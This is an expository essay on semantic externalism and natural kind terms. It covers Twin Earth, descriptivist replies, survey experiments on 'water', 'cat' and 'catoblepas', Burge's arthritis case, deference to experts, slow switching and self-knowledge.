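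Lewis gives another reason not to rely on descriptions alone. The description of water uses the words "lake" and "cause", which must already refer to something. Suppose every word got its reference at once, from whatever assignment of things to words made our whole theory of the world true. Putnam pointed out that almost any world contains enough things for some assignment to make the theory true, so it could hardly be false. Adding a sentence about causation to the theory does not help, since we can reinterpret the word "causation" too.

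Lewis therefore adds a constraint that does not depend on what speakers say or think. Some groupings are more eligible to be referents because they follow real divisions in nature. For example, the silver things are a more eligible grouping than the metal things. If Lewis is right, the critics have a sound objection to anyone who hopes to explain all reference by descriptions. A more modest descriptivist, who explains "water" using words that already refer, can accept that objection.

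### Attacks on the table

The American philosopher Scott Soames objects that what people on Twin Earth call "water" is no evidence about our word, since theirs has a different meaning. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker similarly ask what makes a word in another world count as "water". If the word only has to be spelled the same, it might mean anything there, and "water is watery" could be false. If it has to refer to the same thing as our word, it can never refer to XYZ.

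Chalmers replies that both objections misread the rows. We fill in the second row by asking what we should conclude, using our own word, if we learned that our lakes had always contained XYZ. Nobody in that world has to say "water". We can even take as actual a world that contains only a lump of salt, and conclude that "language exists" is false there, although nobody there could utter the sentence. We have to describe each world without using "water" or similar words, because a description of the XYZ world that included "water is H2O" would already contain the answer.

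Soames and others also point out that "water", unlike "here", refers to the same thing wherever an English speaker goes. David Kaplan, whose analysis of "I" and "here" supplied an early version of the table, agreed that natural kind terms do not change their reference the way "here" does. Chalmers can agree too, because his second row concerns what our own word would turn out to refer to.

The objection has more force against philosophers who treat "water" as short for "the actual watery stuff around here". Soames argues that this analysis gives the wrong results for belief reports. People in another possible world could believe that water is wet without believing anything about our world, but the analysis implies that their belief would be about the watery stuff in ours. Chalmers avoids the objection by denying that "water" abbreviates a description, but a descriptivist who offers the phrase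 as a definition cannot use that defence.

Stephen Yablo, another American philosopher, raises a difficulty that also affects Chalmers's view. A god might exist necessarily even though nobody can prove it by reflection. In that case, reflection could not rule out the hypothesis that there is no god, but the hypothesis would be true in no possible world, so the table would have no row for it. Chalmers doubts that there are real examples of this. The difficulty does not affect "water", since a row for lakes of XYZ is easy to describe.

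### Acts of thinking that include their objects

In *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, Dale Jacquette (2016) defends the view that meaning is in the head. He argues that we can describe what Oscar and Twin Oscar intend in two ways, and that neither supports Putnam's conclusion. If an act of intending includes its object, Oscar's act includes H2O and Twin Oscar's includes XYZ. The acts are then of different types, but Putnam's argument requires the men to be in the same state. If the men intend only the familiar liquid as they experience it, they intend the same thing, and its chemical composition is no part of what they mean. Jacquette compares them to someone who intends to refer to Clark Kent without thereby intending to refer to Superman.

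Jacquette's first description does not give Oscar a narrow state in Putnam's sense, because the act could not be the same act without H2O. A duplicate brain in other surroundings would not perform it, even if the act takes place in the head, as Jacquette may say. His second description amounts to rejecting Putnam's judgement that Oscar's word excludes XYZ. The Clark Kent example does not support that rejection, because a person can refer to Superman without intending to refer to him under that name.

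### When the lakes contain two liquids

In each row so far, the lakes have contained only one liquid. To represent a split, we need a row in which our own lakes turn out to contain both H2O and XYZ. That row's diagonal entry depends on details of the description that made no difference before.

| "Water" means | With both liquids in our lakes, it applies to | Would a third lookalike be water in a world whose lakes contained it? |
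|---|---|---|
| any liquid with the familiar surface properties | both | yes |
| any kind of liquid actually in the lakes around here | both | no |
| the one kind of liquid actually in the lakes around here | nothing | no |
| the dominant kind of liquid actually in the lakes around here | the commoner one, or nothing if neither dominates | no |

Jackson sets out the first three options for a universe that contains both Earth and Twin Earth, and the same options apply to a single planet with mixed lakes. The last option follows from Chalmers's rough description of the primary intension. The first two options classify every sample on the planet the same way and differ only over a liquid that nobody there has encountered. So if a community decided to call both liquids on its planet water, that decision would not show whether it cared about surface properties or about the kinds in its samples.

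The third option has the awkward result that if "water" requires a single kind and there are two, everyone who ever said there was water in the bath spoke falsely. Lewis once accepted this sort of result for any term whose role two things fill equally well, but in *Reduction of Mind* he says it may be better to treat such a term as ambiguous in reference. He compares it to "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. He follows Hartry Field, who had argued that Newton's word "mass" referred indeterminately to two quantities that later physics distinguished. If "water" is ambiguous in this way, "water quenches thirst" is true on both readings, while "water is H2O" is true on one and false on the other.

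Lewis's eligibility constraint does not remove the ambiguity. H2O alone is probably a more eligible referent than both liquids together, but the two together fit more of what people have said about water. If the two liquids are equally common and equally natural, nothing favours either one as the referent.

Chalmers asks what speakers should conclude once they know all the facts about the lakes. This method helps only if their use of the word already favours one conclusion. If well-informed speakers hesitate no matter how long they reflect, the word has open texture at this point, and the table can only show the case as undecided.

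Jackson accepts that an old meaning may be too indeterminate to settle a hard case and that people may then have good practical reasons to change it. But he denies that the new meaning could show what they had meant all along. In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki hold instead that the relevant later theorists determine what earlier speakers referred to. Suppose a sailor on the planet with mixed lakes filled a cask with XYZ in 1750 and called it water, and chemists restricted the word to H2O fifty years later. On Iikawa and Sasaki's view, the sailor was wrong in 1750 if those chemists are the relevant theorists. On Jackson's view, the chemists changed the word's meaning, which does not affect whether the sailor's remark was true, false or undecided.

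## What ordinary speakers say about Twin Earth cases

Putnam's argument depends on the judgement that XYZ is not water, and for decades most philosophers assumed that nearly everyone shares it. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe quote the philosopher Robert Cummins's complaint that people who don't share it "are simply not invited to the games". Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have put cases like Putnam's to students, online participants and chemists. The answers vary a good deal, and much of the variation seems to come from differences in the questions.

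### How much H2O is in water?

The simplest form of the microstructure answer is that people call a liquid water if they think it contains H2O, or enough of it. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested this by asking people to estimate the percentage of H2O in liquids that English speakers do and don't call water. All 159 participants in the four experiments were undergraduates. On average they put tea at 91% H2O and salt water at 83%, although only salt water counts as water. Ratings of how typical and how similar the liquids were suggested that use, location and source also matter. Malt concluded that "water" may have a strict sense for H2O alone, but that people also use it in a broader sense that covers mixtures.

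Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated most of this work online with 276 Italian laypeople and 277 Italian chemists. The laypeople put the H2O content of various kinds of water at 69% on average, and no kind scored above 82%. The chemists' average was 96%. When laypeople rated how typical each kind of water was, their ratings closely followed its importance in human life (a correlation of 0.87) and had no relation to the H2O estimates. For chemists, the H2O estimates slightly improved the prediction of typicality. Chemists were more willing than laypeople to say that a given kind of water is "only partly water", but equally willing to call it a type of water.

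These results count against the idea that people sort liquids by how much H2O they believe is in them. They are weaker evidence about what the word "water" refers to. Someone who thinks that river water is only 60% H2O is mistaken about rivers, but on Putnam's account her word still refers to H2O. The linguist Barbara Abbott offers another explanation of the tea result, which Mazzuca and colleagues summarise: people may think of tea as water with something in it, but call it "tea" because that name is more informative. Neither set of experiments included a question about a liquid that resembles water but contains no H2O.

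### Robot cats

In another of Putnam's stories, all cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. He thought we would go on calling them cats, and that we would be right. Earlier psychologists had asked about single animals that turned out to be unusual, but this story, like most real discoveries of microstructure, is about a whole category.

Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, gave stories of this type to 28 London undergraduates and then, in a second experiment, to 37 more. Each student read 21 stories, three for each of seven kinds: cat, tiger, water, gold, bronze, lemon and oak. In one story, scientists discover that all cats are robots, including the student's own pet, Tibby. In another, Tibby is the only robot. In the third, cats turn out to be unable to miaow, because parasites in their fur make the noise. The students marked six statements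 about each story as true or false, including these two:

- "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal."
- "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars."

If Kripke and Putnam are right, Tibby is a cat when all cats are robots, but not when she is the only robot. For stories about a whole kind, students gave the predicted pair of answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 76% in the second. For stories about one individual, they did so 46% and 47% of the time. Students who didn't give the predicted pair often gave the same answer to both statements. In the whole-kind stories, this happened 31% of the time in the first experiment and 15% in the second.

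Braisby and colleagues take these apparent contradictions as a sign that "cat" has more than one sense. In one sense it covers the familiar animals, whatever they turn out to be, and in another it covers only things that fit our old beliefs about cats. But in the second experiment, 27 of the 37 students said that nobody could consistently call both statements about Tibby true, or both false. Their own answers were not significantly more consistent than those of the other ten.

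The wording may partly explain why students contradicted themselves. Each statement about Tibby has two halves, and a student who marked the second statement true may have been agreeing only that she is a robot. When the statements were simply "Cats do exist" and "Cats do not exist", students contradicted themselves only 4% of the time in the first experiment and 7% in the second. Braisby and colleagues explain these low rates differently, saying that students could agree that cats exist and mean only that the animals in the story do. The data fit both explanations.

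### Does "water" have two senses?

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, also argue that natural kind terms are ambiguous. They asked people about the catoblepas, a bull-like beast described in old natural histories as having a head too heavy to lift. The reports probably came from people who had seen wildebeest. If a description determines what "catoblepas" refers to, there were never any catoblepas. If the word refers to the animals that gave rise to it, catoblepas are wildebeest and do exist. Nichols and colleagues found that people answered differently in different settings, and that some seemed to contradict themselves. They conclude that the word has a descriptive reading and a causal one, and that which one applies usually depends on the conversation. Speakers rarely notice the ambiguity because both readings give the same result in ordinary cases. For example, "There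 is water in the Hoover dam" is true on both.

Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, object that a word is ambiguous only if people regularly use it in each of its senses, and they see no sign that ordinary speakers use "water" in two senses. They also cite a 2009 experiment by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja in which only 17% of participants answered a question about a kind with "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" when given that option.

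Tobia and colleagues worded the two-sided answer differently and got a very different result. In their first survey, 600 online participants each read one story about water, gold or tigers. In half the stories, the new sample had all the surface properties of the familiar kind but a different microstructure (or different genes, for the tigers). In the other half, both the surface properties and the microstructure or genes were different. Participants then chose one of three statements. For water, the first was that the liquid is water and the second that it is not. The third, two-sided statement was that the liquid is water in a sense, but anyone who considers what being water really involves would have to admit that in another sense it is "not truly water at all". The table shows the choices of the 391 people who correctly answered two questions about the story.

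| New sample | Is a member | Is not a member | Two-sided statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same appearance: water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Same appearance: gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Same appearance: tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Different appearance: water | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| Different appearance: gold | 11% | 69% | 19% |
| Different appearance: tiger | 0% | 75% | 25% |

Only a quarter of the participants gave Putnam's answer about a liquid that looks like water. This suggests that appearance mattered to them, not just microstructure.

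In a second survey, 182 people rated the two halves of the long statement separately on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For samples with the familiar appearance, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that "there's a sense in which" the sample belongs to the kind and 4.39 for the claim that it does not truly belong. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

Tobia and colleagues call this a dual character pattern, after earlier work on words like "artist". People say that a painter who cares only about money is an artist in one sense but not truly an artist in another. They hypothesize that people likewise have two criteria for water, one based on surface properties and the other on microstructure, and that the setting affects which one people apply.

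An experiment with 456 people tested whether the setting of a story affects how strongly people agree with a plain statement such as "The liquid from Twin Earth is water". Some read about a town that bans pools of water without approval, where a returning astronaut has filled a pool with the liquid. Others read about a university that requires chemistry instructors to give students a sample of water, where an instructor has handed out the liquid. People agreed more strongly that the liquid was water when they read about the town. They also agreed more strongly that genetically modified salmon were salmon when the fish were sold at a market with a special tax on salmon than when they were used in a fish science class. The salmon story went to 150 online participants and 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness or lack of education is unlikely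 to explain the effect. But the effect was small, with setting accounting for only about 4 to 7% of the variation in ratings.

The stories may have encouraged two-sided answers. Tobia and colleagues took them from another researcher, Corcoran, who had written them without knowing the hypothesis. However, the stories about lookalikes all end with a scientific report that describes the difference as "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". Readers have just learned, then, that the scientific and everyday standards give different results. This remark doesn't appear in the stories about samples with a different appearance, so the remark could explain part of the contrast in the table. The two rules could also have influenced answers, because a participant who thinks the town's ban should cover the astronaut's pool may agree that the liquid is water in order to get that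 result.

### The same case with other questions

Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues tested the ambiguity view on 600 online participants in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023). The participants read about new samples that looked like a familiar kind on the surface but had a different microstructure, such as a water-like liquid containing no H2O. The researchers used three types of question set to find out whether participants counted the sample as a member of the kind. The answers did not fit the predictions of the ambiguity view, and were consistent with microstructure being the only criterion for membership.

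The phrase "there's a sense in which" could explain the disagreement. Most people would accept that there is a sense in which a plastic Christmas tree is a tree, but that ultimately it is not truly a tree. They can accept this without thinking that "tree" has a second literal meaning that covers plastic ones. If the participants who chose the two-sided statement about water understood it this way, they agreed with Putnam and were only acknowledging a resemblance. In that case, people should give fewer two-sided answers when a resemblance isn't enough to justify one, or when they can express the resemblance in some other way. The 2009 result fits this explanation, since "on the one hand yes" commits a person to a real yes. But that experiment also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

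Tobia and colleagues doubt this explanation. In an earlier study, people accepted a similar statement, that a woman who cares for her children only to impress others is clearly a mother in one sense and not a mother at all in another. She is literally a mother, so the first half of the statement can't be loose talk. This shows that people can use such a statement for two literal senses, but it doesn't show that they did so for water.

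Another possibility is that membership comes in degrees. In three experiments published in 2021, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä found that people weighed both appearance and underlying nature, and that their judgements were graded in proportion to how similar a new sample was to standard ones. The first survey by Tobia and colleagues did not offer "partly water" as an answer, so a participant who thought this of the twin liquid might have chosen the two-sided statement as the closest option. Average ratings a little above the midpoint also fit this view. Tobia and colleagues suggest testing it by asking whether a man of five feet eleven is "really tall" in one sense and "really not tall" in another. "Tall" has only one relevant sense, so if people agree, agreement with such statements is poor evidence of two senses.

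Haukioja was an author of both the 2021 and 2023 studies, but their results are hard to reconcile with each other, because if appearance counts towards membership in a kind, microstructure is not the only criterion.

### Getting people to use the word

Devitt and Porter suspected that earlier results were confusing because researchers had asked the wrong type of question. When people are asked what a word refers to, they give an opinion about language, and they can be wrong about a word they use perfectly well. Asking whether a sentence is true is better, because people who call it true are in effect asserting it, but the researcher still chose the words. Devitt and Porter preferred elicited production, in which participants write their own sentences with the word. They hoped the results would vindicate the causal theory, which Devitt has long defended.

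Eighty online participants read a revised version of the catoblepas story and were asked what history of science textbooks should say about catoblepas. Thirty wrote as though the animals were real, 23 wrote as though they had never existed, and 27 gave unusable answers. One of those 27 wrote that catoblepas were wildebeest, "so there is no such thing as Catoblepas".

Devitt and Porter then tried true-or-false questions, and people tended to agree with whichever statement they read. Of 38 people, 34 agreed that catoblepas were real animals that medieval writers had described falsely. Of 40 others, 33 agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. Average confidence in both groups was above 8 out of 10. When another 62 people judged both statements, half contradicted themselves, and nothing in their explanations suggested that they had noticed two meanings.

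Devitt and Porter conclude that their own test was faulty. The participants had first seen the word "catoblepas" only a minute earlier, so it had no established meaning for them that a test could reveal. "Water" doesn't have this problem, but Twin Earth is a fantastical story, and Devitt and Porter are wary of those too.

Martí's *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* describes a later study in which they used a more familiar word and a more realistic story. In the story, a laboratory creates a seed with the look, taste and nutritional content of rice but entirely different genes, and a chef serves it as rice. Most answers agreed with the causal theory, on which the seed is not rice, but a substantial minority did not. People were more inclined to count the seed as rice when the story was set in a botany class, the opposite of what Tobia and colleagues found for salmon.

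Devitt and Porter now think that no single theory fits all natural kind terms. Words that laypeople borrow from scientists, such as "molybdenum", probably follow microstructure. Words with everyday uses, such as "water" and "salmon", may have a single meaning that depends on both surface properties and microstructure. Devitt and Porter think there may be no fact about whether such a word applies when the two conflict. If that is right about "water", then both Putnam and his critics are wrong about XYZ, because past use of the word did not settle whether XYZ is water.

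### First reactions and considered answers

Martí doubts that surveys like these show what people really think. Every year she asks her philosophy students, "If we called birds 'pigs', would pigs fly?" About 80% say yes. After some discussion they see that renaming birds wouldn't give pigs wings. She thinks philosophers should treat survey answers as she treats her students' answers, as first reactions that need further thought, and she doesn't conclude that her students believe in flying pigs.

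Martí also thinks the stories make it too easy to be careless. If a friend with severe allergies could safely eat rice, Martí would not order the friend the new seed without further research. She would also refuse a saline drip containing XYZ, however many people called XYZ water, because substances with different microstructures may behave differently in ways nobody has yet observed.

Her caution is sensible, but it doesn't show that the words exclude the new substances. People who count XYZ as a second kind of water could refuse the drip too, just as they would refuse a drip of pond water. Martí says her main point is about kinds, not words. The new seed and ordinary rice are different kinds, whatever we call them. Mellor could agree and still hold that "water" covers two kinds.

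Martí's point about reflection does help in deciding which variation matters. When people drop an answer once they understand the question, we learn little about their concept from it, but if they still disagree after discussion, they may have different concepts, or the word may have open texture. These experiments also give little evidence that individual speakers switch between two senses. Most compared different people in different settings, and none followed the answers with a discussion like those Martí has with her students.

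Even a clear result in favour of microstructure would not decide between descriptivism and the causal theory, since a description can mention microstructure. Martí gives the example of "tungsten", which some take to mean "the element with atomic number 74".

Nearly all the participants had also grown up long after chemists worked out the composition of water. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a ten-country study by Machery and others, in which people with more education were more likely to give Putnam's answer about a liquid that resembles water. Education may have helped them see what the word had meant all along, or it may have taught them a stricter use, and surveys of people who learned the formula at school cannot show which.

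## Elm, arthritis and the traveller: reference that depends on experts and on place

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. He said his concepts of the two were exactly the same, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) observes that if a speaker like him points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we take the remark to be false. We do not conclude that he uses "beech" for elms.

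Unlike Oscar in 1750, whose neighbours didn't know what water was made of, Putnam had many neighbours who could tell elms from beeches. To show that nothing in his own head made his word "elm" apply to elms rather than beeches, he imagined a Twin Earth where people have swapped the two words. His double there is identical to him molecule for molecule and has the same vague idea of a tree when he says "elm", but his word applies to beeches. The trees on the two planets can be the same, as long as other people use the words differently.

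### The division of linguistic labour

Putnam explains this by saying that a community shares out the work of using a word. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. All of them need the word "gold", but only the testers need to know how to recognise the metal.

Putnam hypothesised that every linguistic community has at least some words whose criteria, the ways of telling whether the word applies, are known only to a subset of the people who use them. The other speakers rely on structured cooperation with that subset to use these words. He compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, whereas one person can use a hammer. "Chair" doesn't work this way, since everyone can recognise a chair. "Water" didn't either until chemistry gave some people a means of telling water from its lookalikes.

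If Putnam is right, an ordinary speaker's state of mind does not fix the extension of "elm", though the state of the whole community may. A descriptivist can accommodate this with a description such as "the trees that people who know about trees call elms", as Lewis did for "beech".

### The man with arthritis in his thigh

Putnam's conclusions were about words. The American philosopher Tyler Burge extended them to thoughts, using an example that needs neither a second planet nor a hidden structure. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, presents it in three steps:

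1. A man who speaks English competently has many beliefs about arthritis. He believes, correctly, that he has had it for years, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
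2. Now suppose that he had lived the same life, physically described, up to the moment when he first reported his fear. He has the same ailments and sensations, and he has heard and spoken the same sounds. But in this community doctors, dictionary makers and informed laypeople use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In this second situation the man's word does not mean arthritis, and he has no other word that does. He therefore does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true.

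The man's thoughts differ between the two situations, although everything inside him is the same. His physical surroundings can be the same too, since people's joints become inflamed in both. Burge attributes the difference to the social environment. His example also goes beyond natural kind terms, because the man could have learned what "arthritis" means from any dictionary, without further research into the disease.

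A critic can reply that the man may never have believed he had arthritis in his thigh. He may instead have had a private notion that covered painful joints and painful thighs alike, and he would then have the same notion in both situations. The best evidence against this is his reaction to his doctor. A man with a private notion could have insisted that he was right in his own sense of the word, but this man admits a mistake. But he might also admit one if he merely wanted to talk as doctors do. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks the argument falls well short of what philosophers on both sides have claimed for it.

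In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge applies the same idea to Twin Earth and disagrees with Putnam's claim that the two Oscars could be duplicates in their thoughts as well as their feelings. When his own pair of twins, both ignorant of chemistry, hope for "some water within twenty miles", the one on Earth hopes for water and the other for what Burge calls twater.

He gives two reasons. First, people normally acquire the concept of water through contact with water or with speakers who have a word for it, and the twin has had contact with neither. Second, if the twin did have beliefs about water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, because there is no water on his planet. But he gets on as well in his surroundings as the man on Earth does, so there is no reason to count only his beliefs as mistaken.

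Putnam summed up his argument in the slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". A review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the slogan misleading. On Burge's view, the twins do have different meanings in their heads, and the outside world helps determine which ones.

### Must a speaker defer?

Philosophers often summarise these cases by saying that laypeople defer to experts. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch reply that this claim is false and that neither Putnam nor Burge made it in the papers that popularised the cases. They distinguish two sorts of deference. A patient who believes what a rheumatologist tells him about his joints defers about the facts, which is sensible. A speaker who wants "arthritis" to refer to whatever rheumatologists use it for defers about meaning. Cappelen and Deutsch deny that anyone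 has to do this to refer.

"Jade, Water and Twin Earth" describes people who don't defer to medical experts about arthritis. Some take a religious guru to be the real authority on it. Others refuse to defer to any expert because they regard expertise as a tool of oppression. Both groups still talk about arthritis when they complain about their joints.

Cappelen and Deutsch also find it hard to say who the experts would be. An authority on inflamed joints may speak only Mandarin and never have heard the word "arthritis". Another may have learned English late and apply the word too widely. If we count only specialists who use the word correctly, something other than their use must already determine what is correct.

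These examples show that an individual can refer to arthritis without intending to defer to anyone, but experts may still affect what the community's word means. In Burge's second situation, "arthritis" has a different meaning because doctors, among others, use it differently. Cappelen and Deutsch would answer that doctors have no special power, since parents can give a name its meaning too. That seems right, but specialists could still have most of the influence over a specialist word.

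A more permissive view requires only that a speaker picked up the word from a community that already used it with that meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) calls this condition "weak deference". Supporters of this view think a language model can meet the condition, because it learned its words from human writing, and that its word "beech" can therefore refer to beeches.

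### When experts disagree, or do not exist yet

Even a speaker who wants to follow the experts may find that they disagree. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, describe two people arguing over whether waterboarding is torture. One relies on a United Nations definition that requires severe suffering, and the other on a 2002 US Department of Justice definition that requires pain rising to the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to the body. They may agree about everything the interrogators did, so investigating the interrogation further would not settle their dispute.

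In another of their examples, a biochemist and an evolutionary biologist disagree about whether a stretch of DNA is a gene. Both think science can discover the nature of genes, so their argument about which science to consult is also an argument about what genes are. De Brabanter and Leclercq add ordinary usage as a third kind of authority, which a speaker can cite against the botanists who classify tomatoes as fruit. Gem laboratories and mineralogists can be rival authorities on a stone, and a machine that consults the people it serves about a word will have to know which of them to ask.

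The division of linguistic labour therefore settles a word's extension only if the specialists agree or the community has some way of choosing between them. Otherwise, the word may have open texture, and people told to ask an expert must still choose which expert to ask.

Speakers can use a term before it has any experts. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that people could talk about COVID before anyone knew how to recognise every case of it. Putnam accepted that "water" had no experts in 1750, and remarked that one could treat the example as a division of labour across time, but he did not develop the idea. De Brabanter and Leclercq develop it by arguing that a speaker who uses "water" for whatever has the nature of the samples defers to future experts, and ultimately to those who will have the last word on the subject, who stand in for the nature of the liquid.

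This works well enough if the lakes contain one liquid. If the samples belong to two kinds, future chemists can report that, but they may not be able to determine from the chemistry which kind should keep the name. If they simply choose, and speakers in 1750 were deferring to them, then what those speakers meant depended on a choice that nobody had yet made. Iikawa and Sasaki accept a result of this sort, and Jackson rejects it.

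### Chemists, biologists and shoppers

Psychologists have tested how far people follow experts. In a 1990 experiment by Malt, participants read about objects that seemed halfway between two categories, such as oak and maple. For natural kinds, 75% chose to "ask an expert", while for artefacts such as boats and ships, 63% chose to "call it whichever you want". However, someone who asks an expert might not accept the answer.

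In *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds*, Braisby (2003) had participants read about water, salt, soap and vitamin C that a manufacturer had transformed so much that the product needed a new chemical formula. Some products still seemed normal in every way, and others had changed slightly, such as water with an unusual smell. When participants were given no one else's opinion, they judged that the product was still water, salt and so on about half the time. Sixty people then read versions in which most chemists said that the product was still the same substance, or that it was not. Another sixty read the same stories with shoppers in place of chemists.

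An earlier study, *Deference in Categorisation* (Braisby, 2001), used genetically modified apples, potatoes, salmon and chickens, with biologists as the experts. When participants were given no opinion, 96% of answers were that a modified apple was still an apple, and likewise for the other foods. The table shows how often participants counted the product as a member of the kind after reading an opinion.

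| Product | Experts say yes | Experts say no | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemically altered | 75% | 10% | 48% | 28% |
| Genetically modified | 88% | 24% | 86% | 64% |

Experts clearly had more influence than shoppers, but people differed greatly. Of the 60 who read about chemists, 30 followed them every time, 6 never changed their answers, 1 always contradicted them, and 23 were inconsistent. Of the 60 who read about shoppers, 9 followed them every time. One participant in the earlier study wrote that whether something is an apple depends on how it looks and tastes to ordinary people, not on what biologists decide.

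Braisby takes the results as evidence that people sometimes classify by microstructure and sometimes by appearance and function. In the stories about chemists, participants knew that the liquid had a new formula, and most still called it water if chemists did. They may have assumed that the change was minor, or they may have deferred to the chemists rather than judging by composition. The design may also have encouraged participants to change their answers, because each of them saw every product twice, once with each opinion.

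Personality also seems to matter. Braisby and Hanlon (2010), in *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, tested forty people on the modified foods and found that 53% always agreed with the biologists, 35% never changed their answers and 13% did some of each. They also asked participants to find simple shapes hidden in complicated figures. In other experiments, people who are bad at this task tend to be more easily swayed by what others say. Here, 89% of those who were bad at it always deferred to the biologists, compared with 23% of those who were good at it. Some of the apparent respect for chemists and biologists may therefore be a general willingness to go along with other people.

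These experiments count against the idea that laypeople treat scientists as the final authority on everyday words. If half a community ignores its chemists about what to call water, the chemists alone probably don't determine what the word applies to. The experiments don't refute the division of linguistic labour, though, since the participant who would not let biologists define apples was still talking about apples.

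### A traveller who does not know he has moved

Suppose someone carries a sleeping man from Earth to Twin Earth and leaves him in a house just like his own. He wakes up, sees a glass of XYZ and thinks that it contains water. According to externalists, his thought is about H2O, so it is false.

In *Other Bodies*, Burge uses a visit to Twin Earth to criticise Putnam's remark that "water" has an indexical component. If "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff we call water around here", visitors from Earth who called XYZ "water" would be right, because "here" would refer to Twin Earth. Putnam himself thinks they would be mistaken.

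Suppose the traveller stays for thirty years without finding out. He drinks and washes in XYZ, and everyone he talks to uses "water" to mean XYZ. Most externalists think that by then he has thoughts about XYZ. Both of Burge's reasons for distinguishing the twins support this. The traveller has had the same sort of contact with XYZ, and with people who talk about it, that gave the locals their concept. And if his thoughts had not changed, nearly everything he believed about his own kitchen tap would have been false for thirty years, even though he managed as well as his neighbours.

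The change must be gradual, because one glass of XYZ is not enough to change what a word refers to after a lifetime of contact with water, and it need not happen on any particular day. Philosophers call this slow switching. Real names have changed in a similar way. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but it came to name the island after Marco Polo and others misunderstood how local people used the name.

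Externalists disagree about what happens to the old content. Suppose the traveller remembers learning to swim in a lake on Earth and thinks, "The water was cold." The American philosopher Peter Ludlow argued in the 1990s that the contents of memories shift with the surroundings, so the new content replaces the old. On this view, the traveller's memory is now about XYZ and is false, though he has forgotten nothing. Burge holds that the traveller can acquire the new content without losing the old. His memory then keeps the content it had on Earth, his thoughts about the kitchen tap have the new content, and he has two concepts that he cannot tell apart. He might instead end up with one broad concept covering both liquids, and both thoughts would then be about that broad kind.

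The joining view explains the memory most naturally. It is harder to apply to a thought such as "water is wet", which concerns no particular place or time and could belong to either concept. The broad concept avoids that difficulty, but it would be a concept that nobody on either planet taught the man. His situation resembles a split, since the samples behind his word now belong to two kinds, and it may be undecided which of them the word covers.

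### Can he know what he is thinking?

People ordinarily know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. In 1989 the American philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that externalism puts this in doubt. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To know something by a certain method, a person must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives by that method.
2. For a traveller who has been through slow switching, thinking about XYZ is a relevant alternative to thinking about water, because it really happens to him.
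3. Reflection cannot rule it out, since the two thoughts seem exactly alike from the inside.
4. So the traveller cannot know by reflection that he is thinking about water.

Burge had already offered an answer to this kind of worry in 1988. The thought "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the thought that water is wet. Whatever makes the contained thought about H2O, or about XYZ, does the same for the whole, so the traveller cannot get the content wrong. Burge compares this with perception. A person can know by looking that there is an apple on the table without first proving that it isn't a fake. Similarly, a thinker can know what he is thinking without knowing what gives his thoughts their content. In effect, Burge rejects the first premise for this type of knowledge.

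Boghossian objects that the answer works only for a thought that a person is having at that moment, not for what he thought an hour ago or has believed for years. He also argues that if we tell the traveller that he has been switched at some time in the past, without saying when, and ask him whether he was thinking about water or XYZ yesterday, he cannot say. The traveller has forgotten nothing, so Boghossian concludes that he did not know yesterday which one he was thinking about.

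This conclusion does not follow unless forgetting is the only way to lose knowledge. A person can also lose it by acquiring a reason for doubt, as someone may stop knowing that an apple is real on hearing that the shop sells wax ones. The traveller had no reason for doubt until he heard about the switch. Still, the example shows that the self-knowledge Burge defends is modest. The traveller can know that he is thinking that water is wet, but he cannot work out by reflection whether this is the same thought he had on Earth. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, Sorgiovanni (2015) argues that the tension is more serious, because slow switching can undermine self-knowledge given Burge's own views about content.

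### An argument that only looks valid

Boghossian made a related point about reasoning in 1992. His example involved the tenor Luciano Pavarotti and a Twin Earth double, but it works with liquids too. Suppose the traveller once learned at school on Earth that water is a compound of oxygen, and has hardly thought about it since. Suppose also that XYZ contains no oxygen. Thirty years after the move, he looks at a glass of XYZ and reasons:

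1. Water is a compound of oxygen.
2. The liquid in this glass is water.
3. So the liquid in this glass is a compound of oxygen.

The conclusion is false. What has gone wrong depends on what happened to his concept.

| What "water" covers in his thoughts | First premise | Second premise | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O only, because no switch has occurred | true | false | valid |
| XYZ only, because the new content replaced the old | false | true | valid |
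| Both liquids, under one broad concept | false | true | valid |
| H2O in the first premise and XYZ in the second, because the new content joined the old | true | true | invalid |

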